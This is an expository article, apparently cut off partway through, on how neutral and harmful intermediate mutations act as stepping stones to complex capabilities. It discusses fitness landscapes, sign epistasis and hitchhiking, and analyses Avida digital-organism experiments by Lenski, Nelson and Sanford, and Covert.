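# How neutral and harmful intermediate steps lead to complex capabilities in evolution and AI search

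## What counts as an intermediate step, and how its role is tested

Natural selection acts on any population whose members differ, pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. This process readily explains how a population improves at something it already does. A complex capability, one that depends on several parts working together, is harder to explain because some of the parts may be useless or even harmful until the others are in place. The same difficulty arises in some search algorithms that copy candidate programs with random changes and keep the highest scorers, because the unfinished programs that lead to the finished one may score poorly.

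### Wright's peaks and valleys

A *genotype* is the heritable description of an individual, such as a DNA sequence, a program, or the code of a software agent. Its *fitness* is its expected reproductive success or, in a search algorithm, the score used to select candidates. Actual reproductive success also depends on luck, so two individuals with the same genotype may leave different numbers of offspring. Over generations, luck alone can make a variant common or rare. This is called *genetic drift*, once known as the "Sewall Wright effect" (Gavrilets, *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*). Drift is strongest in small populations. In a population of ten, a variant with a 5 per cent fitness disadvantage can still displace all its rivals, or reach *fixation*, but this almost never happens in a population of a million.

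At a congress in 1932, the American geneticist Sewall Wright framed the problem of complex capabilities in a way that has lasted. According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, Wright's mentor wanted pictures because he feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. Wright began by noting that five genes with two variants each make 32 genotypes, each of which is one change away from five others and two changes away from ten. With a thousand genes, a cautious guess at the time for a higher organism, the possible combinations far outnumber the particles in the universe, so a species only ever contains a tiny fraction of them.

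The *fitness landscape* assigns a fitness to every genotype in that field and treats genotypes one change apart as neighbours. Østman and Adami's *Predicting Evolution and Visualizing High–dimensional Fitness Landscapes* defines a *local peak* as a genotype whose neighbours all have lower fitness. A *fitness valley* is a set of less fit genotypes between a genotype and a fitter one. Selection takes a species up to the nearest peak and holds it there, even if much higher peaks lie across a valley. Wright concluded, "To evolve, the species must not be under strict control of natural selection." He proposed that large species break up into small local groups and that drift carries some of these off their peak. When one group happens to come within reach of a higher peak, its descendants spread through the rest of the species. Biologists have never settled how often this happens.

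Pigliucci doubts that there was a problem to solve, because if selection merely weeds out the unfit, a population on a modest peak doesn't need to reach a higher one. He also objects to drawing the landscape as a flat contour map, since Wright himself estimated that an accurate picture would need about 9,000 dimensions. This matters because a valley that blocks the way on a map may have a way around it in a space with more dimensions. Even if populations don't need to climb, some lineages have acquired complex capabilities, and the question is how they got there. Østman and Adami describe the main answers besides Wright's. R. A. Fisher thought that environments change often enough for a population to stay on its peak until the landscape changes. Gavrilets argued that in a space of very many dimensions, ridges of equally fit genotypes connect the peaks. Østman and Adami themselves hold that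 large populations carry enough harmful mutations, for long enough, to cross many valleys directly.

### Two sites and four genotypes

The smallest landscape with a valley has two sites, each with two variants. The original variants are a and b, and the altered ones are A and B. The table gives invented fitness values for the four genotypes, in two versions that differ only at aB.

| Genotype | Fitness, valley on both routes | Fitness, one neutral route |
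|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ab | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| aB | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| AB | 1.10 | 1.10 |

In the version with two valleys, the population starts out entirely ab. AB would be 10 per cent fitter, but a single mutation yields only Ab or aB. An Ab individual leaves 95 offspring for every 100 that an ab individual leaves, so without fresh mutations the ratio of Ab to ab shrinks by a factor of 0.95 each generation, to about 60 per cent of its starting value after ten generations and 8 per cent after fifty. The aB mutants disappear faster. Whether Ab spreads under selection depends on its fitness relative to the types already present, so the higher fitness of AB, which does not exist yet, has no effect. Under selection alone the population therefore stays at ab. It can leave if both mutations occur in the same individual at once, if drift fixes Ab or aB, or if a dwindling lineage of single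 mutants acquires the missing mutation before it dies out. How long any of these takes depends on the population size and mutation rate.

A particular kind of epistasis between the sites traps the population. *Epistasis* means that the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the genotype. *Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories* (Weinreich, Watson and Chao, 2005) distinguishes two forms. Under magnitude epistasis, a mutation is always beneficial or always harmful, and only the size of its effect varies. Under *sign epistasis*, the same mutation is beneficial in some genetic backgrounds and harmful in others. Here, changing a to A lowers fitness by 0.05 when b is present and raises it by 0.20 when B is present. Changing b to B lowers fitness by 0.10 when a is present and raises it by 0.15 when A is present. The effects of both mutations change sign, which the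 physicist Krug calls reciprocal sign epistasis.

Weinreich and colleagues proved that only sign epistasis, in which a mutation is beneficial in some genetic backgrounds and harmful in others, can make routes to the highest fitness peak inaccessible. They assume a genetically uniform population in which each new mutation either takes over or disappears before the next arrives, and they call a route selectively accessible if every step raises fitness. Two genotypes that differ at *d* sites have *d*! shortest routes between them, one for each order of mutations, so four differences give 24 routes. Without sign epistasis, each site has one variant that is better in every background, so every step towards the peak raises fitness regardless of the order. With sign epistasis, at least one shortest route to the peak from some genotype is inaccessible. Sign epistasis can also make detours accessible,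 in which a mutation is beneficial for a while and later reverts. Each such detour is two mutations longer than the direct route. The temporary mutation is absent from the final genotype, so comparing only the starting and final genotypes would miss it.

If the fitness of aB is raised to 1.00, the mutation from b to B becomes neutral, and a population can go from ab to aB to AB without losing fitness. By the strict definition this route is still not selectively accessible, because selection doesn't favour the first step. That step depends on drift, which can also reverse it. But selection no longer removes aB individuals, and any that acquire A gain 10 per cent in fitness. The route through Ab is no better than before. Changing one of the four fitness values has removed the valley that the population had to cross, so we can infer little about the surrounding landscape from a valley between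 two genotypes. A third site, not included in the table, could also provide a way around the valley.

### Four kinds of intermediate

An intermediate step may be *rewarded in itself*, meaning that it raises fitness when it appears and selection spreads it for that immediate benefit. It may be *neutral*, changing fitness so little, if at all, that whether it spreads depends on chance. A *harmful*, or deleterious, step lowers fitness in the genotype where it first appears. These labels describe a step's effect when it appears, which can later change in either direction. Draghi and Plotkin (2013) describe two contradictory roles for epistasis, which can undermine the benefit of earlier adaptive changes and can also create new paths to higher fitness.

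A step *useful for another purpose* needs a separate description because its fitness effect does not distinguish it from an ordinary improvement. Selection favoured it for one job, and it later turned out to serve another. Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term *exaptation* for features that now enhance fitness but that selection did not build for their current role. They objected that biologists used "adaptation" both for the history of a feature and for its present usefulness. Darwin had already seen the difference in the skulls of young mammals, whose unfused sutures ease birth and may be indispensable to it. Young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, also have sutures, so he inferred that sutures did not originate as an aid to birth.

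Feathers are the fuller example. In the scenario that Gould and Vrba examine, without vouching for it, feathers first spread because they kept an animal warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped it to catch insects, and only later did the feathered arm become a wing. Every stage paid its way, and none of them paid by flying. Gould and Vrba conceded that such histories are hard to reconstruct, but not impossible: a small running dinosaur with feathers, ancestral to birds, would settle that early feathers were not for flight. (Feathered dinosaurs that could not fly have since turned up in China.)

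Their definition covers more than a change of use. It also includes features that arose for no function, so a neutral change that later becomes useful is also an exaptation. The four labels therefore partly overlap, but they are worth distinguishing because they lead to different predictions. Selection will repeatedly produce rewarded steps, and steps useful for another purpose, as long as the conditions that reward them last. Neutral steps depend on drift, and harmful ones have to persist despite selection against them.

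### Why a worse ancestor proves little

A *line of descent* is the unbroken chain of ancestors from a starting genotype to a later one. A complete line of descent leading to some capability can show that one ancestor was clearly less fit than its parent, but it can't show on its own that this drop in fitness was necessary for the capability to evolve.

In the valley in the table, the line of descent runs from ab through Ab to AB, with fitnesses of 1.00, 0.95 and 1.10, and A turns B from a harmful mutation into a beneficial one. The same three fitnesses would result if B raised fitness by about 16 per cent in any background and happened to arise in one of the few Ab individuals that recurrent mutation maintains in the population. A would then reduce fitness by 5 per cent with or without B, and would spread only because it was in the same genome as B. The two cases differ in the fitness of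 aB, which is 0.90 in the first and about 1.16 in the second, but aB does not appear in the line of descent.

Geneticists know the second history as *hitchhiking*. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, introduced the term mainly for neutral variants that get a lift from selection on a neighbouring gene. Harmful ones can travel in the same way if the beneficial change outweighs them. How far the lift extends depends on recombination, the reshuffling of genes between chromosomes. Let *s* be the advantage of the favourable mutation, *p*₀ its initial frequency and *c* the rate at which recombination separates it from the neighbouring site. For organisms with a single set of genes, the variant that was *not* on the lucky chromosome ends up with roughly this fraction of its former share:

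(*c*/*s*) × ln(1/*p*₀)

A mutation with a 10 per cent advantage spreads through a population of a million, and recombination separates it from a neighbouring site at a rate of one in a thousand. Under these conditions, a variant at that site that the winner's genome lacks keeps about 13 per cent of its original share. Without recombination, it keeps nothing. This happens when organisms or programs copy themselves whole, because everything in the winner's genome goes to fixation together, including mutations that did not contribute to its advantage.

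Another possibility is *compensation*. Drift fixes a harmful mutation A, then a later mutation B repairs the damage, so fitness goes from 1.00 to 0.95 and back to 1.00. A third change, C, then produces the new capability, but would have done so equally well in the original ab background. B depended on A, because without A there was nothing to repair, but the capability depended on neither. To recognise compensation, Weinreich and colleagues look at control populations that evolve without the original damage. If the supposed repair would have been beneficial in any background, it should arise in the controls too.

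In the remaining case, the worse ancestor really was needed, but "needed" has more than one sense. A *stepping stone* is an intermediate that makes a later capability reachable or more likely, whatever the intermediate's own fitness. A step is strictly necessary only if no other route would have led to the capability. In the table's valley, a population that gains one mutation at a time must pass through a harmful genotype, but either Ab or aB will do. The population has to cross the valley only if no change at another site provides a bridge.

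### Removing a step and replaying from it

In the *removal test*, an experimenter undoes or prevents an intermediate step and checks whether the later capability still appears. The simplest version takes the finished genotype AB and changes A back to a. If the resulting aB does as well or better, A was a passenger, at least by the end. If the capability collapses, the finished genotype depends on A. Either result can mislead about how the capability first arose. Later mutations may have come to rely on A even though the capability arose without it, so removing A now destroys the capability. Or A may have been essential when the capability arose and become unnecessary since.

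In a more thorough version of the test, the experimenter returns to the moment when A appeared, removes or blocks it, and lets evolution continue. This directly tests whether the capability needed A, but the experimenter has to compare many runs with the step against many without it, because a capability that fails to appear after the removal might have failed to appear anyway. The result also applies only to the particular change removed. If blocking Ab makes no difference, the population may have crossed the valley through aB instead, so the result doesn't show that harmful steps played no part.

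The *replay test* restarts evolution, or the training of an AI system, many times from a stored intermediate and counts how often the capability recurs. Replays from successive points along a line of descent show where the capability became more likely. Suppose that 2 in 100 runs reach the capability from the ancestor just before A, and 40 in 100 reach it from the ancestor just after A, all given the same amount of time. A is then a stepping stone. The two successes from before A are evidence that it was not indispensable, provided that those runs did not acquire A again. If the stored points were thirty mutations apart, the same figures would show that something between them mattered, but only a removal test on single changes could show whether it was A.

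Failed replays are harder to interpret than successful ones. If none of 20 replays produces the capability, its true chance per run could still be as high as 14 per cent, since at that rate 20 failures in a row happen about one time in twenty. A hundred failures in a row lower that ceiling to about 3 per cent, but no number of failures lowers it to zero, and they don't show what would happen in a larger population or over a longer time. Both tests also require experimenters to have the ancestors or be able to rebuild them exactly, which they can't do for most of the history of life. This is a large part of the appeal of digital organisms, self-copying computer programs whose every ancestor an experimenter can store, edit and run again.

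## Simple functions that are rewarded and later built upon

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) traced the evolution of a complex capability in digital organisms, with a record of every ancestor. The capability was a logic function that finds the positions at which two strings of zeros and ones agree. The programs that evolved it typically needed 28 instructions to perform it. It appeared in nearly half of the populations in which simpler calculations were also rewarded, and in none of the populations in which those calculations earned no reward.

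### Programs that copy themselves

The experiment ran on a software platform called Avida. Ofria and Wilke write in *Avida* that the physicist Chris Adami tried in 1992 to make self-copying programs evolve arithmetic by giving the successful ones extra processor time. He and two colleagues began developing Avida the following year and kept this reward.

An organism in Avida is a short program with its own simulated processor, which has three registers, each holding a string of 32 zeros and ones, and two stacks for storing numbers. The genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Any sequence of instructions will run, but most do nothing useful. Some instructions move numbers around or do arithmetic, others read a number in or write one out, and a few let the program reproduce by reserving memory, copying its genome there one instruction at a time and splitting off the copy. In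 the 2003 experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. Each new genome also had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and the same chance of losing one. For an ancestor with 50 instructions, that is an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring.

Each population occupied a grid of 3,600 cells. An offspring went into its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, at random, and killed whatever was there. Programs that copied themselves faster therefore tended to fill the grid, but luck also mattered a good deal. According to Ofria and Wilke, about half of all organisms die under this rule before producing any offspring. Every run started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program in which 15 instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Each run lasted 100,000 units of simulated time, or nearly 16,000 of the ancestor's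 generations.

An organism could speed up its processor by reading two 32-bit strings and writing the correct result of a logic function at all 32 positions. The only logic operation among the 26 instructions was NAND ("not and"), which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so programs had to build the other functions from NANDs. Performing a function that needed at least *n* NANDs multiplied the organism's speed by 2 to the power *n*. An organism could earn this reward only once per function in its lifetime.

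| Function | Gives 1 where | NANDs needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | ×2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | ×2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | ×4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | ×4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | ×8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | ×8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | ×16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | ×16 |
| EQU | the inputs are equal | 5 | ×32 |

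The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs both NAND and AND runs eight times as fast as one that performs neither. An organism's fitness is the product of these rewards and how efficiently it copies itself.

### Equality in five NANDs

EQU was the target of the experiment. The *Supplementary Information* of Lenski and colleagues (2003) includes a hand-written program that performs EQU in 19 instructions, five of them NANDs. The next table shows the result of each of those five operations for each combination of a digit from A and a digit from B.

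| Step | Operation | A,B = 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A NAND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | NAND |
| 2 | B NAND step 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | OR_N |
| 3 | A NAND step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | OR_N, inputs exchanged |
| 4 | step 2 NAND step 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | XOR |
| 5 | step 1 NAND step 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | EQU |

Every intermediate value in this circuit is a function that Avida rewards. A program that carried out only step 1 and wrote out the result would double its speed. Writing out the result of step 2 would multiply its speed by 4, and the result of step 4 by 16. Step 3 adds no reward because both versions of OR_N count as the same function. A lineage could in principle build EQU in order and be rewarded at almost every step. It would still have to evolve the instructions that store each value and retrieve it when needed, which take up more of the hand-written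 program than the NANDs do.

### Taking the rewards away

When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which they still rewarded EQU by a factor of 32 but didn't reward the simpler functions. None of these evolved EQU. Fifty failures are compatible with a true chance of up to about 6 per cent per run, far below the 46 per cent observed when all nine functions were rewarded. The populations rewarded only for EQU tended to have smaller genomes and shorter generations, so they tried more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million in the fully rewarded populations. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions.

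In a third set of runs, the experimenters withheld the reward from one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 per cent, and at least once under every combination, so no single function or pair of functions had to be rewarded for it to evolve. Withholding these rewards may have made EQU less likely to evolve, but this is uncertain. The rate was 46 per cent with all eight rewarded, and if withholding rewards made no difference, chance alone would produce a drop this large about 8 per cent of the time.

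Organisms can still perform an unrewarded function as a by-product of something else. But Lenski and colleagues also looked at the 23 organisms whose offspring were the first in their populations to perform EQU. These parents performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven, and each of the eight functions was missing from at least one parent. Populations evidently needed some rewarded functions to evolve EQU, but no particular one. The minimum number is unknown, because the experiment tested no number of rewarded functions between six and zero.

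Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function whose components were useful too. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded. This seems to correctly answer the claim that mutation and selection cannot build a function with many interdependent parts. The experimenters chose which functions to reward, but they did not supply a program that performs EQU or a sequence of mutations leading to one. In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into an organism that performs EQU, but the successful lineages took between 51 and 721 mutational steps.

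The reply is less useful for judging how often nature provides such a series of rewards. The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala made a related complaint in O'Neill (2003), *Digital Evolution*: "Computers can give you only what you put in." Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain that population genetics can be used to work out how a population will move across a given fitness landscape, but not to work out the landscape itself. In Avida, the designers supplied the landscape and built the series of rewards into it. The rate of 23 successes in 50 runs therefore applies to that landscape, and we can't assume it holds for another.

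### How large the rewards have to be

Even the smallest reward in the 2003 experiment doubled an organism's fitness, which very few mutations in nature do. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, tested smaller rewards. They gave all nine functions the same reward, which they varied from 1 to 100 per cent between runs, and counted a function as evolved if at least half of the population performed it at the end. At 7.5 per cent or less, no function evolved. At about 20 per cent, half of the functions evolved. Nelson and Sanford concluded that selection in Avida cannot act on small benefits, and that small-effect mutations may be a substantial barrier to progressive evolution in general.

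Sanford, a plant geneticist, publicly rejects standard evolutionary theory. He testified at hearings on evolution in Kansas in 2005 and, according to Education Week's *Reporter's Notebook* (2005), put the Earth's age between 5,000 and 100,000 years. His views are a reason to check the experiment carefully, but its validity depends on its design.

The design made the rewards equal as well as smaller. Under the 2003 scheme, a mutant that loses AND and gains EQU becomes eight times as fit. If both functions earn 10 per cent, the same mutant gains nothing, and one that loses two functions while gaining EQU ends up about 9 per cent less fit. In the 2003 experiment, 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU removed at least one function that the parent had performed. Equal rewards therefore create a fitness valley before EQU that the original experiment did not have. Nelson and Sanford argue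 that graded rewards would have changed little, because even the simplest functions failed to evolve when the reward was 7.5 per cent. That is a reasonable argument for NOT and NAND but not for EQU.

The failure of the simplest functions needs another explanation. Nelson and Sanford say that drift takes over below the threshold, but the formula they quote for when this happens, 1/(2*N*), gives 0.014 per cent for a population of 3,600, several hundred times smaller than the rewards that failed. Random deaths in Avida will raise the figure, but mutation probably matters more. Nelson and Sanford's organisms had 100 instructions and averaged 0.85 mutations per generation, nearly four times the rate for the ancestor in 2003.

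To see the effect, suppose that a function depends on ten instructions. At their error rate of 0.75 per cent per instruction copied, a fraction *u* of about 7 per cent of offspring lose the function. If organisms with the function leave 1 + *s* offspring for each one that the others leave, and if we ignore drift and the chance of regaining the function, the share of the population that has it settles at

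((1 + *s*)(1 − *u*) − 1) / *s*

With a reward of 10 per cent, about 20 per cent of the population keeps the function. With a reward below about 8 per cent, the function disappears. At the mutation rate used in 2003, the same 10 per cent reward would keep the function in 73 per cent of the population. These figures are rough because I assumed that the function needs ten instructions, and functions differ in how many they need. But the calculation shows that mutation alone can cause the breakdown at roughly the reward size where Nelson and Sanford found it. They lowered the mutation rate in one set of runs, but only with the original large rewards, so they never tested whether a lower rate would preserve functions with small rewards.

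The criterion of half the population can also miss stepping stones, because an intermediate function doesn't have to be common to be built upon. A function that 20 per cent of the grid performs counts as not having evolved, even though any of those 720 organisms could produce the next improvement.

Nelson and Sanford are still right that Avida's usual rewards are far outside the biological range. With the default settings, fitness in their runs rose about 20 million-fold in 10,000 generations, while it rose about 48 per cent over as many generations in a long-running *E. coli* experiment. Their runs with no rewards also agree with the 2003 result. Seven of the simpler functions arose by mutation alone in at least some of 20 runs, but none reached 4 per cent of a population, and XOR and EQU never appeared. Mutation kept producing the simpler functions, but they did not last without a reward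 large enough to offset their loss.

### One lineage in 111 steps

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population. They counted as steps only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent, and EQU appeared at step 111. Of these 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful.

The lineage performed no functions for the first 16 steps. At step 17 it gained NAND, which doubled its fitness. Step 20 destroyed NAND but produced OR_N, which earned twice the reward, and NAND returned two steps later. The lineage continued to gain functions and to replace some that earned smaller rewards with others that earned larger ones. By step 100 it performed seven of the eight simpler functions. The exception was XOR, the last stage before EQU in the hand-written circuit. No ancestor in this lineage earned the reward for XOR, although some may have calculated it internally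 without outputting it.

To find out which instructions EQU depended on, the experimenters took the first organism that performed it and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank. EQU failed when any one of 35 instructions was replaced, and 22 of those were also necessary for at least one simpler function. Eight of the 35 came from the original ancestor and 27 had evolved since, all but one of them before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. The last mutation completed a mechanism whose other parts had mostly spread, or at least survived, while serving other functions. The experimenters had a record of these earlier uses, so EQU is a documented case of what Gould and Vrba called exaptation.

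Shared instructions also explain why a new function so often broke an old one. In a later Avida study, *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) looked for populations that were trapped because they could not improve one function without damaging another. They found that even strongly overlapping functions seldom constrained evolution for long, because new mutations kept providing ways out.

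### The harmful steps

Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3 per cent, and may have hitchhiked with beneficial mutations that soon followed. Step 84 deleted one of the organism's copying instructions and lowered fitness by 7 per cent. It probably hitchhiked too, since the next step produced OR and nearly doubled fitness. At step 88, an insertion restored a copying instruction and recovered the loss. Step 63 cut fitness by about two thirds, but the next mutation, in a distant part of the genome, compensated for the damage. Nothing suggests that EQU depended on either of those two mutations.

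Step 110 replaced a single instruction, which destroyed NAND and halved the organism's fitness. Only two individuals ever had this genotype. Within about two of the ancestor's generations, a second mutation two places away in the genome produced EQU and destroyed AND. Gaining EQU multiplied fitness by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, so fitness rose eightfold. Over the two steps, fitness almost quadrupled.

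The harmful mutation could still have been a passenger that contributed nothing to EQU. To test this, Lenski and colleagues took the first organism that performed EQU and reversed only the mutation from step 110. EQU disappeared. Because they used the first such organism, no later mutation could have made EQU depend on the harmful one. In terms of the two-site landscape, they had built aB, the genotype that the lineage never passed through, and found that the second mutation did not produce EQU without the first. A mutation that halved fitness when it arose had become beneficial one step later, which is sign epistasis.

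They repeated the test in the other populations. In 5 of the 23, the mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU was harmful, and in 3 of those 5, reversing it abolished EQU. Three in 23 may be an underestimate, because the test went back only one step and would have missed an essential harmful mutation that occurred earlier. But the result shows only that three particular genotypes depended on a harmful mutation. Their populations might have reached EQU by another route if that mutation had never occurred, since most of the successful populations had no harmful mutation at that stage.

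Barton and Zuidema found the harmful steps less surprising than Lenski and colleagues did. Drift will establish some harmful mutations in a population of only 3,600, and in asexual organisms, others will spread alongside beneficial ones. They also estimated how often a population should find a pair of mutations like steps 110 and 111. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction *s* lasts for about 1/*s* generations. If the first mutation arises at rate μ₁ and its partner at rate μ₂, successful pairs arise at a rate of roughly μ₁μ₂/*s*, compared with μ₁ for a mutation beneficial by itself.

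In the 2003 experiment, one particular instruction replaced another at a given site about once in 10,000 copies. With *s* at one half, the formula implies that a population of 3,600 would find one particular pair of mutations about once every 14,000 generations, or about once per run. Three populations found such a pair just before EQU, presumably because many different pairs would have worked. Barton and Zuidema pointed out that most living organisms have much lower mutation rates per site, so this would seldom happen in them. The formula multiplies the rates of the two mutations, so if each were a thousand times lower, a population of the same size would find such pairs a million times less often.

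The reversals don't show whether harmful mutations made EQU more likely overall. Lenski told O'Neill in 2003 that he was already running an experiment that checked each mutation before it occurred and allowed or blocked it based on its effect on fitness.

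## What happens when harmful mutations are forbidden

In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), Covert, Lenski and colleagues reported an experiment of the kind Lenski had described ten years earlier. They let some populations of digital organisms evolve normally and prevented others from acquiring any harmful mutations. The normal populations ended up fitter. Covert had already described the work at greater length in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010).

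### Two ways to block a mutation

Covert used Avida, with the same nine functions and rewards as in 2003. He ran 50 populations under each set of rules. Each population started from one organism that could only copy itself, grew to at most 10,000 organisms, and evolved for about 45,000 generations. He fixed the genome's length at 50 instructions. Each offspring had a 25 per cent chance of having one instruction changed and never had more than one change, so a population could not cross a fitness valley through two simultaneous mutations. He also sterilised organisms that copied themselves inaccurately, because they would have introduced extra mutations he did not control.

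Before an offspring entered the population, the software ran its genome on a separate simulated processor, calculated its fitness and compared this with its parent's. It classed the mutation as beneficial, neutral, harmful or lethal (the offspring could not reproduce). If that class was forbidden, the software either undid the mutation, which made the offspring an exact copy of its parent, or replaced it by undoing it and mutating the genome again until it got a permitted one. After a hundred failed attempts at replacement, it sterilised the offspring.

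Each method has a side effect that could lower fitness even if harmful mutations were useless. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 mutations are lethal, 30 are harmful but not lethal, and 30 are neutral or beneficial. Undoing the harmful ones leaves 70 mutations, so the population has less new variation and may adapt more slowly. Replacing them keeps the total at 100, but the replacements come from the other classes in their usual proportions, so about 57 of the 100 are now lethal. A drop in fitness under both methods is harder to attribute to side effects than a drop under only one.

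Covert added a version that replaced lethal mutations as well as harmful ones. Its populations received only neutral and beneficial mutations, at close to the full rate, which should have given them an advantage over the unrestricted controls. He also ran versions that ignored any mutation that changed fitness by less than 1 per cent, because such small effects hardly alter an organism's prospects.

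### Fitness with each class of mutation removed

Covert compared the treatments by taking the most common genotype in each of the 50 populations at the end of the run and finding the median fitness of these genotypes.

| Forbidden mutations | Versions | Median final fitness compared with the unrestricted controls |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | Significantly lower in all five |
| Neutral | 5 | Lower in all five, significantly in three |
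| Harmful and neutral | 5 | Significantly lower in all five, and lower than without neutral mutations alone |
| Lethal | 2 | No significant difference |

All five ways of forbidding harmful mutations lowered the median, and the differences among the five could have been due to chance. The version that replaced both harmful and lethal mutations is the most telling, because its populations had no shortage of mutations and no extra deaths but still did worse than the controls. The versions that allowed mutations that reduced fitness by less than 1 per cent also did worse, so the controls must have benefited somewhat from mutations that did appreciable damage.

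However, in every version at least one of the 50 populations reached the highest fitness found among the controls, so it was possible to get there without harmful mutations. Harmful mutations as a class were stepping stones to high fitness, but a population starting from the original ancestor did not strictly need them.

The results for neutral mutations are less consistent. Covert included these treatments partly to check his method, since biologists already thought that neutral mutations matter. Two of the five versions did not differ significantly from the controls. He suggested that this was because both counted a mutation as neutral only if fitness stayed exactly the same, and so let through many mutations with tiny effects. This can't be the whole explanation, because fitness did fall significantly in a third version that used the same strict definition. That version replaced neutral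 mutations but not lethal ones, so extra lethal mutations may have contributed to the fall. The clearest evidence comes from the version that undid every mutation with an effect below 1 per cent. Because it didn't replace those mutations with new ones, it added no extra lethal mutations, and its populations still ended up significantly less fit than the controls.

Covert found that populations hardly adapted at all when both harmful and neutral mutations were forbidden, which left only mutations that raise fitness immediately. Forbidding neutral mutations alone was far less damaging, and he inferred that populations without them had been using harmful mutations as a partial substitute.

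### What became of 626 harmful mutations

A lower median shows that some harmful mutations helped, but not which ones or how. Covert therefore examined the line of descent of the most common final genotype in each of the 50 control populations. Together these lines contained 22,263 mutations, 1,746 of them harmful when they appeared. He followed the 626 that had reduced fitness by more than 1 per cent.

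For each of these, he compared the fitness of every later ancestor that still carried the mutation with the lineage's fitness just before the mutation arose, to see whether the lineage had recovered. He also compared each ancestor with a copy in which he had undone only the harmful mutation, to see what effect the mutation now had. If the lineage has recovered but the copy is fitter than the ancestor, the mutation is a hitchhiker and a later beneficial mutation has compensated for it. If the lineage is fitter than before and the copy is less fit than the ancestor, the mutation has become beneficial through sign epistasis.

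He stopped following a mutation once it had become neutral or beneficial, had disappeared from the lineage, or had reached the final genotype.

| Fate of the harmful mutation | Number out of 626 | Median number of mutational steps it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed harmful while the lineage became fitter than before (hitchhiking) | 158 | 2 |
| Stayed harmful, and the lineage did not recover | 146 | 4 |
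| Became beneficial, and the lineage became fitter than before | 106 | 30 |
| Became neutral, and the lineage returned to its earlier fitness | 60 | 9.5 |
| Other combinations | 156 | not given |

Only 53 of the 626 mutations were still present in the final genotypes, and 36 of those 53 had become beneficial while the lineage rose above its earlier fitness. This share is large mostly because selection tends to remove mutations that stay harmful, so the ones left at the end will mainly be those whose effect has changed. Of all 626 mutations, 106 (17 per cent) became beneficial in this way, which is a better guide to how often a harmful step becomes beneficial. Even that figure is too high for harmful mutations in general, since most of them never get onto a successful line of descent.

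### Separating needed steps from lucky ones

A mutation that becomes beneficial may still have been unnecessary, so Covert replayed evolution with and without each of the 36 surviving mutations. For each one, he started 20 populations from the first organism that carried it and 20 from that organism's parent, and ran them for 20,000 units of simulated time, or roughly 3,600 generations. He replaced any new harmful mutation in all of these populations, so the parent's descendants could not cross a fitness valley and the mutant's descendants could not cross a second one.

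If the parent could easily improve without first losing fitness, the populations started from it should have done at least as well as the others, since they began with higher fitness. But in 11 of the 36 cases, the populations started from the harmful mutant ended significantly fitter, and the parent's populations never did significantly better. Six of the 11 mutants led to at least a tenfold advantage in final fitness, because their descendants gained new functions. The other five led to smaller gains through faster copying. In the remaining 25 cases, the mutant's populations had the higher median in 13 and the parent's in 11, with one tie.

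In a blog post about the 2013 paper, Covert gives the same two numbers and describes the 11 mutations as necessary for their populations' continued evolution. The replays support the narrower claim that, in those 11 cases, the parent's descendants did worse for about 3,600 generations when they could not take any harmful step. They might have caught up in a longer run, and a different harmful mutation might have worked as well.

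Eleven of the more than 22,000 mutations on the lines of descent is about one in 2,000, which is probably an undercount. The eleven can have occurred in at most 11 of the 50 populations, which seems a small number to explain a drop in the median under every version of the ban. Covert replayed only mutations that survived to the end of the run, so he left out 70 of the 106 that had become beneficial. Some of those 70 may have been essential for a while before disappearing. His method also missed cases in which one harmful mutation replaced another at the same site and only the second turned out to be useful.

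Covert made the same comparison for 90 harmful mutations that had become neutral. Overall, the populations started from the mutants did not do measurably better or worse than those started from their parents.

### A faster copy loop that blocked EQU

One of the 11 cases shows how an improvement can trap a population. The lineage already performed all of the nine functions except XOR and EQU. A mutation then shortened its copy loop, the set of instructions that copies the genome, and more than 10,000 organisms carried the resulting genotype. Two mutations later, a mutation in one organism reversed this improvement. A neutral mutation followed, and then one that produced EQU.

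| Genotype | Organisms that carried it | Instructions executed to produce one offspring | Fitness relative to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent with the faster copy loop | 907 | 251 | 1.00 |
| Harmful mutation added | 1 | 282 | 0.91 |
| Neutral mutation added | 28 | 282 | 0.91 |
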